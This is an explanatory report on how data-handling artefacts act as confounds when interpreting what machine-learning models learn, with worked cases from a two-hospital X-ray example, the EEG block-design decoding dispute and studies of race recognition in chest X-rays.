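# Data artefacts as confounds when interpreting the features that machine-learning models learn

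## What a learned feature is, and how the handling of data can create one

A data artefact is a pattern that comes from how people produced or handled the data, not from the phenomenon the data should show. Suppose one hospital's X-ray machine leaves a small bright mark in the corner of every image, and that hospital treated most of the pneumonia cases in a dataset. The mark then correlates with pneumonia in that dataset, although it has nothing to do with lungs. The experimental sciences have long dealt with artefacts, but they are a particular difficulty in machine learning because training adjusts a model to use whatever regularities in its data help it predict, and the mark can help as much as a shadow on the lung. A model that relies on the mark may predict very well, and people may mistake what it learned for a discovery about the disease.

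This has some practical importance because scientists now study trained models to learn about something other than the model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the use of neural networks in protein-structure prediction, materials discovery, weather forecasting and medical imaging, and anyone whose network predicts well will want to know what it has learned. They can learn about proteins or lungs from a pattern in the network only if the pattern came from proteins or lungs. In the X-ray collection, the hospital is a confound, meaning a factor that varies together with the one of interest, so that people can mistake an effect of either for an effect of the other. A model that uses a confound to get the right answers on its own dataset is taking a shortcut.

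### Training, features and probes

Most commonly, a model learns from labelled examples, such as photographs each marked "cat" or "dog". The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program computes the model's output for some photographs, measures how far the output is from the labels, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies which aspects of a photograph the model should use. Engineers exclude some photographs from training, called the held-out data, and measure the finished model's accuracy on them to check that it has not simply memorised the rest.

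A feature, in the broad sense, is a property of the input, or a pattern of activity inside the model, that helps the model produce its output. Philosophers of science have pointed out that researchers use the word for three different things. In the cat-and-dog network, a parametric feature is a group of weights, or the activity those weights produce. Individual parameters generally have no simple scientific interpretation, so researchers translate them back into a diagnostic feature, which is something visible, such as a patch of pixels that looks roughly like a pointed ear. The real-world feature is the ear itself, a stable property of cats that exists whether or not anyone photographs them.

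A network that seems to respond to a cat's ear may also be sensitive to the background pixels around it. If most owners photograph their cats on sofas and their dogs on lawns, the network could rely heavily on that background, and a researcher who looks at the patch of pixels and sees an ear would not notice. There can also be more than one interpretation. Networks with the same task and similar data can arrive at different parameters, and different methods of interpretation can produce conflicting pictures. For example, astronomers who interpreted networks for maps of cosmic matter got dense peaks from one method and empty voids from another. A researcher studying cats can reject implausible pictures because she already knows what an ear is, but when the aim is a new discovery, she has no such knowledge to guide her choice.

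This report often refers to two tools, attribution methods and probes. An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output, usually shown as a heat map over an image or a set of highlighted words. A probe is a simple classifier, sometimes just a single direction in the space of a network's internal activity, that researchers train on that activity to test whether some piece of information can be read from it. For example, researchers could run a thousand photographs through the cat-and-dog network, record the activity in one layer, and train a probe to classify each photograph as a room or a garden from that activity alone. If the probe succeeds on new photographs, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it when it outputs "cat". A probe is also trained on a dataset, so it can pick up an artefact just as the network it is meant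 to explain can.

### From the phenomenon to the model's input

Philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward distinguished data from phenomena in 1988. On their account, phenomena have stable characteristics that a variety of procedures can detect, whereas data are "idiosyncratic to particular experimental contexts" (quoted in Feest 2022, *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*). Woodward (1989) gave the example of the bubble chamber photographs that physicists at CERN used to detect neutral currents, a kind of particle interaction. A photograph's appearance depends on the neutral currents, but also on the accelerator beam, the dimensions of the chamber, the liquid inside it and the timing of the camera. This dependence is not a defect, since there would be no data without a chamber and a camera.

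A medical image goes through a similar series of steps. The disease occurs in a population, and somebody decides which people to examine, at which sites and in what order. A technician chooses the machine, its exposure settings and the patient's position. A person or a software default then sets the image file's format, resolution and level of compression. Compression discards fine detail by a fixed rule, which leaves regular traces. An analyst excludes poor images, corrects known errors and normalises the values, which means putting measurements from different sources on a common scale. Finally, engineers crop and resize the remaining images, arrange the data in the form the model accepts (for a language model, this includes the words and layout around a question), and divide it into training and held-out sets. At some point in this process, a person or another program also assigns the labels.

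Most of these choices do not create a confound. If every patient goes through the same bad scanner, the images are worse and the model is probably less accurate, but it cannot use the scanner's peculiarities to tell ill people from healthy ones. It can once the choice varies with the label, for instance when ill people go through one scanner and healthy people through another. Biologists call a difference between groups of samples a batch effect if it arises from where, when or with what equipment the samples were processed. A batch effect becomes a confound when the batches correlate with the groups under study.

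Cleaning data can fail to remove artefacts, although researchers expect it to. Colaço (2024), in *When remediating one artifact results in another*, describes a case from brain imaging. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity, and researchers had used it on people at rest to estimate which brain regions work together. They reported that short-range connections start strong in children and weaken with age, while long-range ones strengthen. Researchers later found that head movement in the scanner raises many short-distance correlations and lowers many long-distance ones, so a group that moves more will look less mature regardless of its actual brain activity. Once they accounted for the movement, the maturation pattern usually disappeared, and one of them called the result an artefact.

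These researchers had known about head movement and thought they had corrected for it. Their standard correction shifted and rotated the images back into place, but it did not remove the disturbance that a moving head causes in the magnetic gradients on which the measurement depends. Datasets cleaned with later, more elaborate corrections showed new artefacts from the subjects' breathing. Colaço argues that a correction intervenes in the whole arrangement, so one should not assume that it affects only the factor it targets.

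### When a pattern counts as an artefact

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) formally defines a dataset artefact for text classifiers. Let f be a function that gives 1 if an input x has some property and 0 if it does not. The property may be the presence of a single word or something more abstract, such as how much vocabulary two sentences share. Let y be the label, D the distribution from which the training data came, and D* an ideal distribution that represents the task people want the model to learn. Then f is a dataset artefact if f(x) correlates with y in D but not in D*. Sampling directly from D* is impractical, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining, as a stand-in, well-trained experts who label cases carefully drawn from the population on which the model will be used.

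Whether a feature counts as an artefact depends on D*, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues' example of film reviews shows. The task is to decide whether a review is favourable. Some reviewers write a score into the text ("6/10"), and a model can use the score and neglect the prose. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a model on such reviews and then altered the scores in 100 test reviews. Deleting the score changed the model's verdict in 9% of them. Replacing it with ten minus the score changed 34%, and setting it to 1 in favourable reviews and to 10 in unfavourable ones changed 38%. So the model does use the scores, but most verdicts stayed the same even when the score contradicted the review, which suggests that the prose matters a good deal too. People who give a film nine out of ten generally did like it, and this holds well outside the dataset. The score counts as an artefact only because Pezeshkpour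 and colleagues take the task to be inferring sentiment from free text, which presumably contains no scores, and under a different D* it would be a legitimate clue.

An older discussion in the philosophy of science reached much the same point. The anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen was observing a synthetic biology laboratory at Princeton where two researchers spent months trying to persuade reviewers that their main finding was not an artefact. She found no standard definition of the term, so she wrote one with the philosopher Carl Craver in *Experimental Artefacts*. Colaço quotes the causal half of their definition, under which an artefact is a systematic deviation in the data that comes from causes other than the target of the study and breaks or weakens the relation that lets the data indicate the target. The other half is pragmatic, in that what counts as an artefact depends on what the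 researcher is trying to learn. *One researcher’s artifact is another’s result*, an article from the two scholars' university, WashU, illustrates this with sonograms, where kidney stones produce a sparkle on the screen. An anatomist treats the sparkle as an artefact because there are no sparkles in a kidney, while a physician looking for stones reads it as a sign that something is scattering the sound waves in a distinctive way.

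Craver and Dan-Cohen ask what caused the deviation, while Pezeshkpour and colleagues ask only whether a correlation persists in an ideal sample. A correlation can fail to persist for reasons that have little to do with instruments or files. When a step in the handling of data is suspected, the causal definition is more informative, because an investigator who applies it has to look for that step. Both definitions depend on a purpose, but once somebody has fixed what the data should show, it is a matter of fact whether the sparkle comes from the kidney's anatomy or from the behaviour of sound.

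Feest's account differs slightly, because it places the fault in the inference. Researchers use background assumptions to draw conclusions from data, and in her view artefacts occur when one or more of those assumptions are false. For the X-ray collection, the false assumption would be that images of ill and healthy patients differ systematically only in the illness. This seems right about how people are misled, but it is also useful to have a term for the thing in the data, whether or not anyone has yet drawn a conclusion from it. This report uses "data artefact" for that.

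### Two hospitals

Suppose hospital A contributes images of 450 ill and 50 healthy patients, and hospital B contributes images of 50 ill and 450 healthy patients. Each hospital's machine leaves a distinctive mark on its images. A model that uses only this mark will label all of A's patients ill and all of B's healthy. It will be correct for 450 of the 500 patients at each hospital, an accuracy of 90%.

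Computing the AUC separately for each hospital reveals the model's reliance on the mark. Computing accuracy separately does not, because the model classifies 90% of patients correctly at both A and B. The AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen ill patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over all 1,000 patients, the mark-reading model has an AUC of 0.90. Within each hospital, every patient carries the same mark and gets the same score, so every comparison is a tie and the AUC is exactly 0.5.

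A second model uses a real shadow on the lung, which appears in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones at both hospitals. A third model gives the mark and the shadow equal weight, and when they indicate different diagnoses, it picks either one with equal probability.

| | Mark only | Shadow only | Mark and shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all patients | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy within either hospital | 90% | 90% | 90% |
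| AUC, all patients | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| AUC within either hospital | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy if each hospital sent 250 ill and 250 healthy patients | 50% | 90% | 70% |

Accuracy on the original collection does not distinguish the three models. The third model ranks the patients best because the sign and the mark together carry more information about this dataset's labels than either alone. This suggests why training tends to pick up an artefact even when a real sign is available. The within-hospital AUC identifies the model that reads only the mark, but does not distinguish the other two. The mark is constant within a hospital, so it does not affect how patients there are ranked, however heavily a model relies on it elsewhere. The last row does distinguish them, because illness and hospital vary independently there (a crossed design), and the mixed model's accuracy falls by twenty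 points.

Even the crossed design can balance only the factors that researchers have thought of and recorded. If staff at both hospitals send their sickest patients to a particular machine, a trace of that machine would still look like a sign of disease after researchers balance the hospitals.

### The data question and the mechanism question

This example raises two questions, and it is easy to answer one with evidence for the other. The data question is whether a pattern comes from the phenomenon or from the making and handling of the data. The mechanism question is whether and how a model represents and uses the pattern, wherever it came from. Pezeshkpour and colleagues separate the two, noting that a given model may or may not exploit a given artefact. They add that methods that only count which words occur with which labels can find candidate artefacts but cannot show whether any model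 relies on them.

All four combinations of answers occur. The mark-reading model uses an artefact. The shadow-reading model was trained on data containing the same, equally predictive mark but does not use it, so an audit that checked only correlations in the dataset would wrongly suggest that it does. Cardiology offers a plausible example of a model using a real pattern. *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals* (Beer, Eini-Porat and Goodfellow, 2020) introduces a way to prevent a network from learning a known, hand-designed feature of heart recordings, which forces it to look for something else. The paper concludes that, for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, networks are likely rediscovering features that people already knew. The evidence that these features are real comes largely from the earlier work that established them rather than from the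 network.

The remaining combination is a real pattern that the model does not use. The shadow is visible in every image that the mark-reading model processes, but it does not affect the output. In a subtler case, a probe can detect the shadow in the network's internal activity even though the output would be the same without it. A researcher with only the probe's result might well report that the network diagnoses pneumonia from the lungs. To find out what the network uses, she would have to change something and watch the output, for example by pasting B's mark onto A's images, much as Pezeshkpour and colleagues altered the scores in film reviews.

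Even if she does this properly and learns exactly what the model computes, she still has no answer to the data question. In genomics, researchers commonly use importance measures to find the stretches of a sequence that a network relies on. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) warns that such explanations "do not guarantee that such connections exist in reality", though it grants that they supply useful first hypotheses. A perfectly faithful explanation of the mark-reading model would correctly point to the corner of the image, but it takes knowledge of hospitals and X-ray machines to see that the corner has no bearing on pneumonia.

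High accuracy on held-out data from the same source settles neither question. Suppose the engineers had set aside 200 of the 1,000 patients at random. On average, the held-out set would contain 90 ill and 10 healthy patients from hospital A, and 10 ill and 90 healthy from B, so the mark would predict illness there just as it does in the training data. In terms of the formal definition, the held-out set is a second sample from D, but one wants to know about D*. Adding more patients does not help either. Artefacts are stable, as Colaço emphasises, and unlike random error they do not average out with more data from the same arrangement. A held-out test does show that the model has learned some regularity and has not memorised individual cases. It does not show which regularity the model has learned, since all three models in the table would score the same 90%.

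Regular patterns can also arise from the way the model or the analysis method transforms the data. These patterns are processing artefacts, and the philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued that they may include some of the odd patterns to which image networks respond. If so, checking for a faulty scanner or a spreadsheet error would not reveal their source.

### The horse that was actually smart

Shortcuts in machine learning are usually illustrated by Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to small involuntary movements of its questioners. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, holds that neural networks develop substructures that do some of what concepts do for humans, without quite being concepts. He calls these functional concept proxies. The Clever Hans problem occurs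 when a proxy tracks a subtle property of the training and test data that does not hold elsewhere, as sometimes happens. Boge's Actually Smart Hans problem is the reverse possibility, that a network trained on a vast and poorly understood dataset might develop a proxy for something that generalises well and for which no human yet has a concept.

Boge's leading example of a network that exceeded expectations is AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. In the 2020 round of CASP, the field's regular assessment of such methods, its predictions came within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases. Boge's motto is a remark by the staff of Foldit, an online protein-folding game, that the earlier AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

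Boge's own worry is this gap between prediction and understanding. It also means that the strangeness of a pattern is weak evidence that the pattern is an artefact. Researchers who discard every feature they cannot interpret will remove some hospital marks, but they may also remove a real property of the disease. Researchers who trust whatever predicts will keep both. AlphaFold2's result is stronger evidence than an ordinary held-out score because the assessors chose proteins whose structures were not yet public, and a quirk in the existing records would have helped little in predicting them. A comparable test for the X-ray model would use images from hospitals that had no part in the training data. If an uninterpretable feature still predicted illness at a dozen such hospitals, with different machines and referral habits, it would be hard to argue that the feature was an accident of the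 first two, even though the radiologists would still not know what it was.

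## Brain recordings: when the order of recording predicts the picture seen

In the two-hospital example, the confound was the location of the scan. The time of a measurement can also be a confound, and this was central to a dispute about brain recordings. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is cheaper and more portable than MRI, but the signal is weak and noisy. Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues nonetheless reported in *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification* (2016) that a neural network could use less than half a second of EEG to tell which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at.

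Seven volunteers watched 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The photographs came from 40 classes (dogs, grand pianos, pizzas and so on), with 50 in each, and each stayed on the screen for half a second. Spampinato and colleagues used the responses to 80% of the photographs to train an LSTM, a type of network that processes a sequence one time step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. They used another 10% to choose between versions of the model and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy was about 40%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier result they cited was 29%, with only 12 classes. A 2017 conference version used six volunteers and 128 electrodes instead of 32, and the accuracy rose to 82.9%.

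They trained a second network to predict the EEG features from a photograph, so that a computer could use the predicted features to classify new photographs. They presented this as the first image classifier driven by human brain signals.

### How a block gives away its class

The volunteers saw all 50 photographs of one class in a row, which took 25 seconds. A black screen followed for 10 seconds, and then the next class began. Researchers call this a block design. Each volunteer saw each class in only one block, so all of a person's recordings for dogs came from one 25-second stretch and all of those for pianos came from another.

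An EEG signal also changes for reasons unrelated to what a person is looking at. The electrical potential of the skin drifts, the contact between electrode and scalp varies, and people become tired or distracted. Recordings made close together therefore resemble each other more than recordings made several minutes apart.

The division into training and test data made this resemblance useful to the classifier. On average, 40 of the 50 photographs in a block went into the training set and five into the test set. If the division was random, there was about a 97% chance that a test photograph from the middle of a block had at least one of its immediate neighbours in the training set. A classifier could match the state of the signal to that recorded for the neighbouring photographs, identify the block and output "dog" without any information about the test photograph. This would count as correct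 on the held-out test.

### The same photographs in random order

In *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, Li, Johansen and colleagues first reanalysed the 2017 data, which the original team had released. Several standard classifiers did as well as the LSTM or better. The classifiers also did not need the full half-second response. The LSTM was still correct 92.9% of the time when given a single millisecond of signal, taken at a random moment while the photograph was on the screen. This is odd if the classifier relies on how the brain processes a picture, because that processing takes several hundred milliseconds.

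They then made new recordings of six volunteers at Purdue University, with the same 2,000 photographs and the same timing. They kept the blocks in one condition and shuffled the photographs in the other, so that each group of 50 contained a mixture of classes. As a control, they also gave each group of 50 in the shuffled recordings a single arbitrary label. A dog and a piano in the same group then had the same label, which a classifier could predict only by recognising which stretch of the recording a signal came from.

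The table gives the results for the one volunteer in the study's first version, *Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018). The SVM is an older method that separates classes with flat boundaries, and the 1D CNN is a network that slides small filters along the signal from each electrode. "Filtered" means that a filter had removed activity below 14 Hz (cycles per second), which includes the slow drift, and above 71 Hz.

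| Order and labels | Signal | LSTM | SVM | 1D CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, true classes | Unfiltered | 63.1% | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Blocks, true classes | Filtered | 22.4% | 4.5% | 60.5% |
| Random order, true classes | Unfiltered | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Random order, true classes | Filtered | 2.9% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Random order, arbitrary group labels | Unfiltered | 76.7% | 100.0% | 95.4% |
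| Random order, arbitrary group labels | Filtered | 9.2% | 2.7% | 47.7% |

The SVM's accuracy on the unfiltered signal fell from 100% to chance when the order became random, and returned to 100% when the labels followed the recording time again. The other five volunteers showed the same broad pattern. Across all six, the 1D CNN's average accuracy was 53.4% on filtered block recordings with true classes and 53.3% on filtered random-order recordings with arbitrary labels. With arbitrary labels, its accuracy varied widely between volunteers, from 19.2% to 84.1%.

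The 2017 paper described a filter that would have removed the slow drift, but its authors later told Li and colleagues by email that they had not applied it. When the Purdue group removed everything below 14 Hz from the original data, the original code's accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%. Filtering is not a complete remedy, though, because the 1D CNN still recognised almost half of the arbitrary groups (last row of the table).

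In another test, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on one block recording of a volunteer and tested them on a second recording of the same person. When both recordings presented the classes in the same order, accuracy on the unfiltered signal was much lower than before but still above chance. For one volunteer, they made another recording with the classes in a different order, and accuracy fell to chance. The volunteer had seen the same photographs each time, so the above-chance accuracy with matching orders probably depended on the time since the start of the recording.

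Li and colleagues also tested the claim about computer vision by replacing the EEG features with random numbers that were similar for photographs of the same class but otherwise meaningless. They used these numbers to build an image classifier, as the original team had done with brain data, and tested it on 30 classes from another collection. It was 95.9% accurate, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary image network on which they had built it. The EEG features had therefore contributed nothing beyond what random codes for the classes could supply.

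### The reply

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) accepted that they had inadvertently used unfiltered data and that slow drift had inflated the original accuracy, but they denied that drift explained all of it. After filtering, the original model reached 21.8% at best, but their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, reached 48.8% using only activity between 55 and 95 Hz. They argued that such fast activity cannot carry a correlation that lasts for minutes.

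This is less secure than it sounds, because the strength of a fast oscillation can change slowly, for instance if a muscle in the face gradually tenses. In the Purdue control, frequencies above 14 Hz contained plenty of information about recording time, although the 55–95 Hz range was not tested separately.

Palazzo and colleagues also tested their classifiers on recordings from the black screens between blocks. They reasoned that a classifier that had learned to recognise the time should assign a black-screen recording to the class shown just before or just after it. Chance for this was 5%, and their classifiers scored between 3.8% and 9.1%. The result is evidence against a strong, steady drift in the filtered data. But they had trained the classifiers only on signals from people watching two photographs a second. Brain signals during a black screen may be so different that a classifier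 would fail on them even if it could recognise the time while people watched photographs. The test also provides little evidence about the original 82.9%, because they had already filtered out the slow activity.

Their best evidence comes from their own random-order experiment, with six volunteers and 25 photographs per class. When they trained EEG-ChannelNet on all the volunteers together, it scored 40.5% on the original blocks but only 15.8% on the random-order recordings with arbitrary labels. The two corresponding scores at Purdue had been almost identical. If time were the only thing a classifier could use, the 25-point gap would need another explanation. The random-order experiment had half as many photographs to train on and took place in one session instead of four, which might explain it. When they used the true classes, every method they tried scored between 2.1% and 3.0%, which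 is chance, so neither laboratory could identify the class of a photograph once the order was random.

Palazzo and colleagues also have an explanation for this. Recognising an object takes several hundred milliseconds, so when photographs follow each other every half second, the response to a dog overlaps with the response to the piano after it. In a block, the overlapping responses belong to the same class, and a person who sees fifty dogs in a row will probably think about dogs. They add that the Purdue volunteers sat for more than 23 minutes with no reported break, whereas the original sessions lasted a few minutes. Bored volunteers would produce weak responses and a lot of drift.

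All of this is plausible and may well explain why drift was so strong at Purdue. But it does not resolve the problem with the original result, because a short session with attentive volunteers still has each class in a single block. Nor does their argument that pooling the volunteers, as the original study did, makes it harder for a classifier to use any one person's drift. When they tested this by adding a strong time pattern to their block recordings, pooling reduced the 1D CNN's accuracy from 66.8% to 8.7%, but it raised the accuracy of EEG-ChannelNet, the network that had produced their 48.8%, from 80.3% to 91.6%.

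### What remains when the order is random

The overlap between responses and the shortage of data are fair objections to the first random-order experiments. *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, another study from the Purdue laboratory, by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, largely answered them. One man viewed 40,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, in random order over ten sessions. Each photograph stayed on the screen for two seconds, followed by a one-second blank. The researchers found a clear brain response to the onset of the images in all 100 runs, so he was evidently looking at them. However, each run still lasted about 20 minutes, longer than Palazzo and colleagues recommend.

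The best of eight classifiers, a compact network called EEGNet, was correct 7.0% of the time. The 1D CNN reached 5.1% and the SVM 5.0%, while the original LSTM and EEG-ChannelNet did no better than chance. EEGNet reached 7.4% with half of the data, so more recordings of the same kind would probably not help much. With only two classes to distinguish, the SVM reached 70.8%, though this was for the easiest of 780 possible pairs. A single EEG response seems to contain some information about the class of the object, but far less than one would infer from an accuracy of 82.9%.

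Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the task is infeasible with current methods. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one person's brain, and it applies only to single viewings. More recent studies often set a different task. *Brain-to-Image Generation* (2026) averages the EEG from repeated viewings to reduce noise, then tests whether a model can identify the right concept from a fixed list. The model has never trained on recordings of that concept, so it cannot have memorised when the concept appeared. Scores on this task are not comparable with the 7%, because averaging makes the signal clearer and the chance level depends on the length of the list.

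*CrossPT-EEG* (2024), a benchmark for the same kind of decoding, keeps closer to the old design. To limit the effects of time, it trains on the first 30 images of each category and tests on the last 20. This is better than dividing the images at random, because most test images no longer have an immediate neighbour in the training set. But if a category's images appear consecutively, the last 20 still come from the same part of the session as the first 30, so a drift that lasts for minutes will affect both sets similarly. Showing the images in random order is safer because the recording time then cannot help predict the class, even if the drift is strong or its cause is unknown.

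### Why looking inside the network would not have helped

Suppose a perfect explanation of the 2017 network showed that it outputs "dog" whenever the slow voltage at one electrode is within a certain range. This would answer the mechanism question, but the voltage might be a sustained response to dogs or whatever that electrode happened to register during those 25 seconds. These possibilities can't be separated using one person's recordings, because that person saw all the dog pictures in that one block. In the two-hospital example, each hospital at least had both ill and healthy patients to compare, but no block contains more than one class.

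Testing a classifier on a different person does not easily avoid this problem. Li and colleagues trained on five of the original volunteers and tested on the sixth, and accuracy fell to chance. This would be expected if the classifier relied on each person's drift, but EEG differs so much between people that a classifier trained on real responses might also fail on someone new. When Ahmed and colleagues tested across people using random-order recordings, the best classifier reached only 3.6% accuracy.

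In the 2016 study, the original team examined what their network used by training it on different portions of the response. The period from 320 to 480 milliseconds after a photograph appeared gave slightly better accuracy than the first 160 milliseconds. They suggested that processes outside the visual cortex, perhaps to do with forming a concept of the object, played a key role. The recordings could not support this idea, though it was reasonable, because a classifier can recognise the block from any portion of the response. Later work on the 2017 recordings mapped which electrodes mattered for which class. Li and colleagues objected that such maps show only how much information each electrode carries about the state of the brain during a block.

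A classifier's mistakes can sometimes hint that it has learned the order of recording. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) examines EEG recordings of people who imagined writing letters of the alphabet, with each letter in its own block. The errors cluster between alphabetical neighbours such as f and g, and not only between letters that the hand forms in similar ways. If the blocks followed alphabetical order, neighbouring letters were recorded close together in time, and the decoder may have learned when each letter was recorded. Testing this would require recording the letters again in a different order.

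## X-rays: patient race, diet and the settings of the machine

Li and colleagues could shuffle the photographs and rerun the EEG experiment. Researchers who study hospital X-rays can rarely do this, because the images come from ordinary care, where the choices of doctors and technicians may vary with a patient's illness, age or race. A model can learn from those choices or from real differences between bodies, so a surprising result has at least two possible explanations.

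Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to classify patients by race (Asian, Black or White) from medical images alone, which radiologists generally believe to be impossible. The patients had reported their own race, and the researchers treated race as a social category, not as a synonym for genetic ancestry. Most of the images came from three collections of chest X-rays: MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston (53,073 patients); CheXpert, from Stanford (65,400); and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta (90,518).

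The AUC for each group measures how well a model separates that group's patients from everyone else. The AUCs were between 0.97 and 0.99 on held-out images from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on images from one of the other two collections. For other kinds of scan, Gichoya and colleagues had fewer patients and distinguished only Black from White patients. The AUC was 0.96 for CT scans of the chest, 0.91 for X-rays of the neck, 0.87 for X-rays of the hand and 0.81 for mammograms. The CT model still reached 0.87 and 0.90 on scans from two other sources.

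### Ruling out explanations one at a time

Gichoya and colleagues listed differences between patients that might reveal race and tested them in turn. In some tests they trained a model to predict race from the suspected variables, without the images.

| What the model received | Dataset | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 |
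| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |
| Diagnostic labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.54–0.61 |
| Diagnostic labels | CheXpert | 0.52–0.57 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build | Emory chest X-rays | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | Emory mammograms | 0.81 |
| Chest X-ray | All three collections | 0.97–0.99 |

Body-mass index (weight relative to height) and breast density predicted race barely better than guessing. This rules out the variables as the hospitals recorded them, but models could still be using physical differences that those records miss. For example, an X-ray shows where a patient carries weight, which body-mass index doesn't capture.

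A stricter test is to keep the suspected variable roughly constant and use the images again. Among patients of similar body-mass index, the image models had AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays had no recorded abnormality, the AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.95, about the same as for all patients. However, a model trained on a version of MIMIC-CXR with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, which alone can make a model worse, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to disease.

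Gichoya and colleagues tested whether models were relying on bone density to identify race. Earlier studies had found higher average bone mineral density in Black patients than in White patients, and dense bone looks bright in an X-ray. The researchers capped pixel brightness at 60% of the maximum and trained new models on the altered images. The AUC for Black patients was still 0.960 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.945 on CheXpert. They acknowledge that they could not check whether some bone remained visible.

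The researchers also degraded the images. A low-pass filter, which keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, reduced the AUC substantially only once the images were badly blurred. Models trained on images put through a high-pass filter, which does the reverse, still performed well when the radiologists in the team could not recognise the images as X-rays. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the study, reports an AUC between 0.63 and 0.66 at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels. It also reports that blacking out any one of nine equal parts of the image left the AUC for White patients at 0.90 or 0.91, and that the top left part alone gave 0.87. Heat maps from an attribution method did not highlight any consistent region.

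These tests make it unlikely that the signal comes from a mark in the corner, as in the two-hospital example, because it would disappear when that corner was removed. The signal is spread over the whole image and over coarse and fine detail. We would expect this if bodies differ throughout, but also if something changed the brightness, contrast or scale of the whole image.

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, examined whether race information lies in the grey levels rather than the physical structure. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that Burns and colleagues could identify race from a histogram alone, which counts how many pixels have each grey level and contains no shapes. But a larger body changes the histogram by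 absorbing more radiation, and a different exposure setting changes it too, so the result narrows down where the race information is but doesn't identify its source.

Gichoya and colleagues also found that models trained on images from a single type of machine, or from a single hospital location, still predicted race well. They added that all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert went through the same locations and processes, "presumably independently of race".

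Even within one hospital, some patients walk to the radiology department while others have their X-ray in bed. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* reports that the patients in MIMIC-CXR came disproportionately from intensive care and emergency admissions, and that technicians took 60.5% of the frontal images with portable machines. Good results at other hospitals don't rule out a shortcut either. If American hospitals tend to X-ray similar groups of patients in similar ways, the same shortcut can work in both Boston and Atlanta. The preprint argues that scanner settings and technicians' habits may contribute but are insufficient on their own.

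### Window width, field of view and view position

Lotter pursued this possibility in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), a study of three properties of an X-ray image that do not come from the patient's body.

A detector records many more levels of intensity than a screen or an ordinary image file can show, so software selects a range of recorded values, called the window, and spreads the available shades of grey over it. Values below the window become black and values above it become white, and the window's width determines the contrast. *Assessing the effect of scanning parameter on the size and density* gives two settings for CT, where the scale assigns 0 to water and about −1,000 to air. The lung window is 1,200 units wide and centred on −500, so it covers −1,100 to 100 and shows the texture of air-filled lung. The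 soft-tissue window is 320 units wide and centred on 50, so it covers −110 to 210, and the same lung looks almost entirely black. Conventional X-rays have no such fixed scale, but software applies a window to them in the same way.

Field of view is how much of the body the image includes. In a tight image the lungs fill the frame, while a wide one also shows the shoulders, the upper arms and some empty background. The field of view depends on the technician and the size of the patient, and it changes if someone later crops the file.

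View position is the direction of the beam. In a posteroanterior (PA) image, the patient usually stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back. In an anteroposterior (AP) image, the beam enters through the chest, often because the patient is too ill to stand and a technician has brought a portable machine to the bed. The heart is then farther from the detector and looks larger. Doctors allow for this. *Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection* classes a heart as enlarged if it takes up more than 55% of the width of the chest in a standing patient, or more than 58% in one lying down.

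A researcher can vary window width and field of view in software, by recalculating the grey levels of an existing image or by cropping and enlarging it. If a race model's scores then change, the processing must be the cause, because the patients are the same. View position is harder to test because nobody can turn an AP image into a PA image afterwards. Researchers have to compare patients who had one view with patients who had the other, and these patients differ in health. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* reports that, across 112,104 X-rays, AP images had higher odds of several recorded abnormalities, and more than three times the odds of consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Some of that difference comes from how AP images look, and some from sicker people being given AP X-rays.

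View position seems to matter most for later work. Sutariya and Petersen cite Lotter's study as evidence that it is a major contributor to race detection. Careful researchers now also control window settings. For *Multimodal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection on Chest Radiography*, a team combined several collections, standardised the window settings and compared a sample of the converted files with the originals.

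### Underdiagnosis and the choice of threshold

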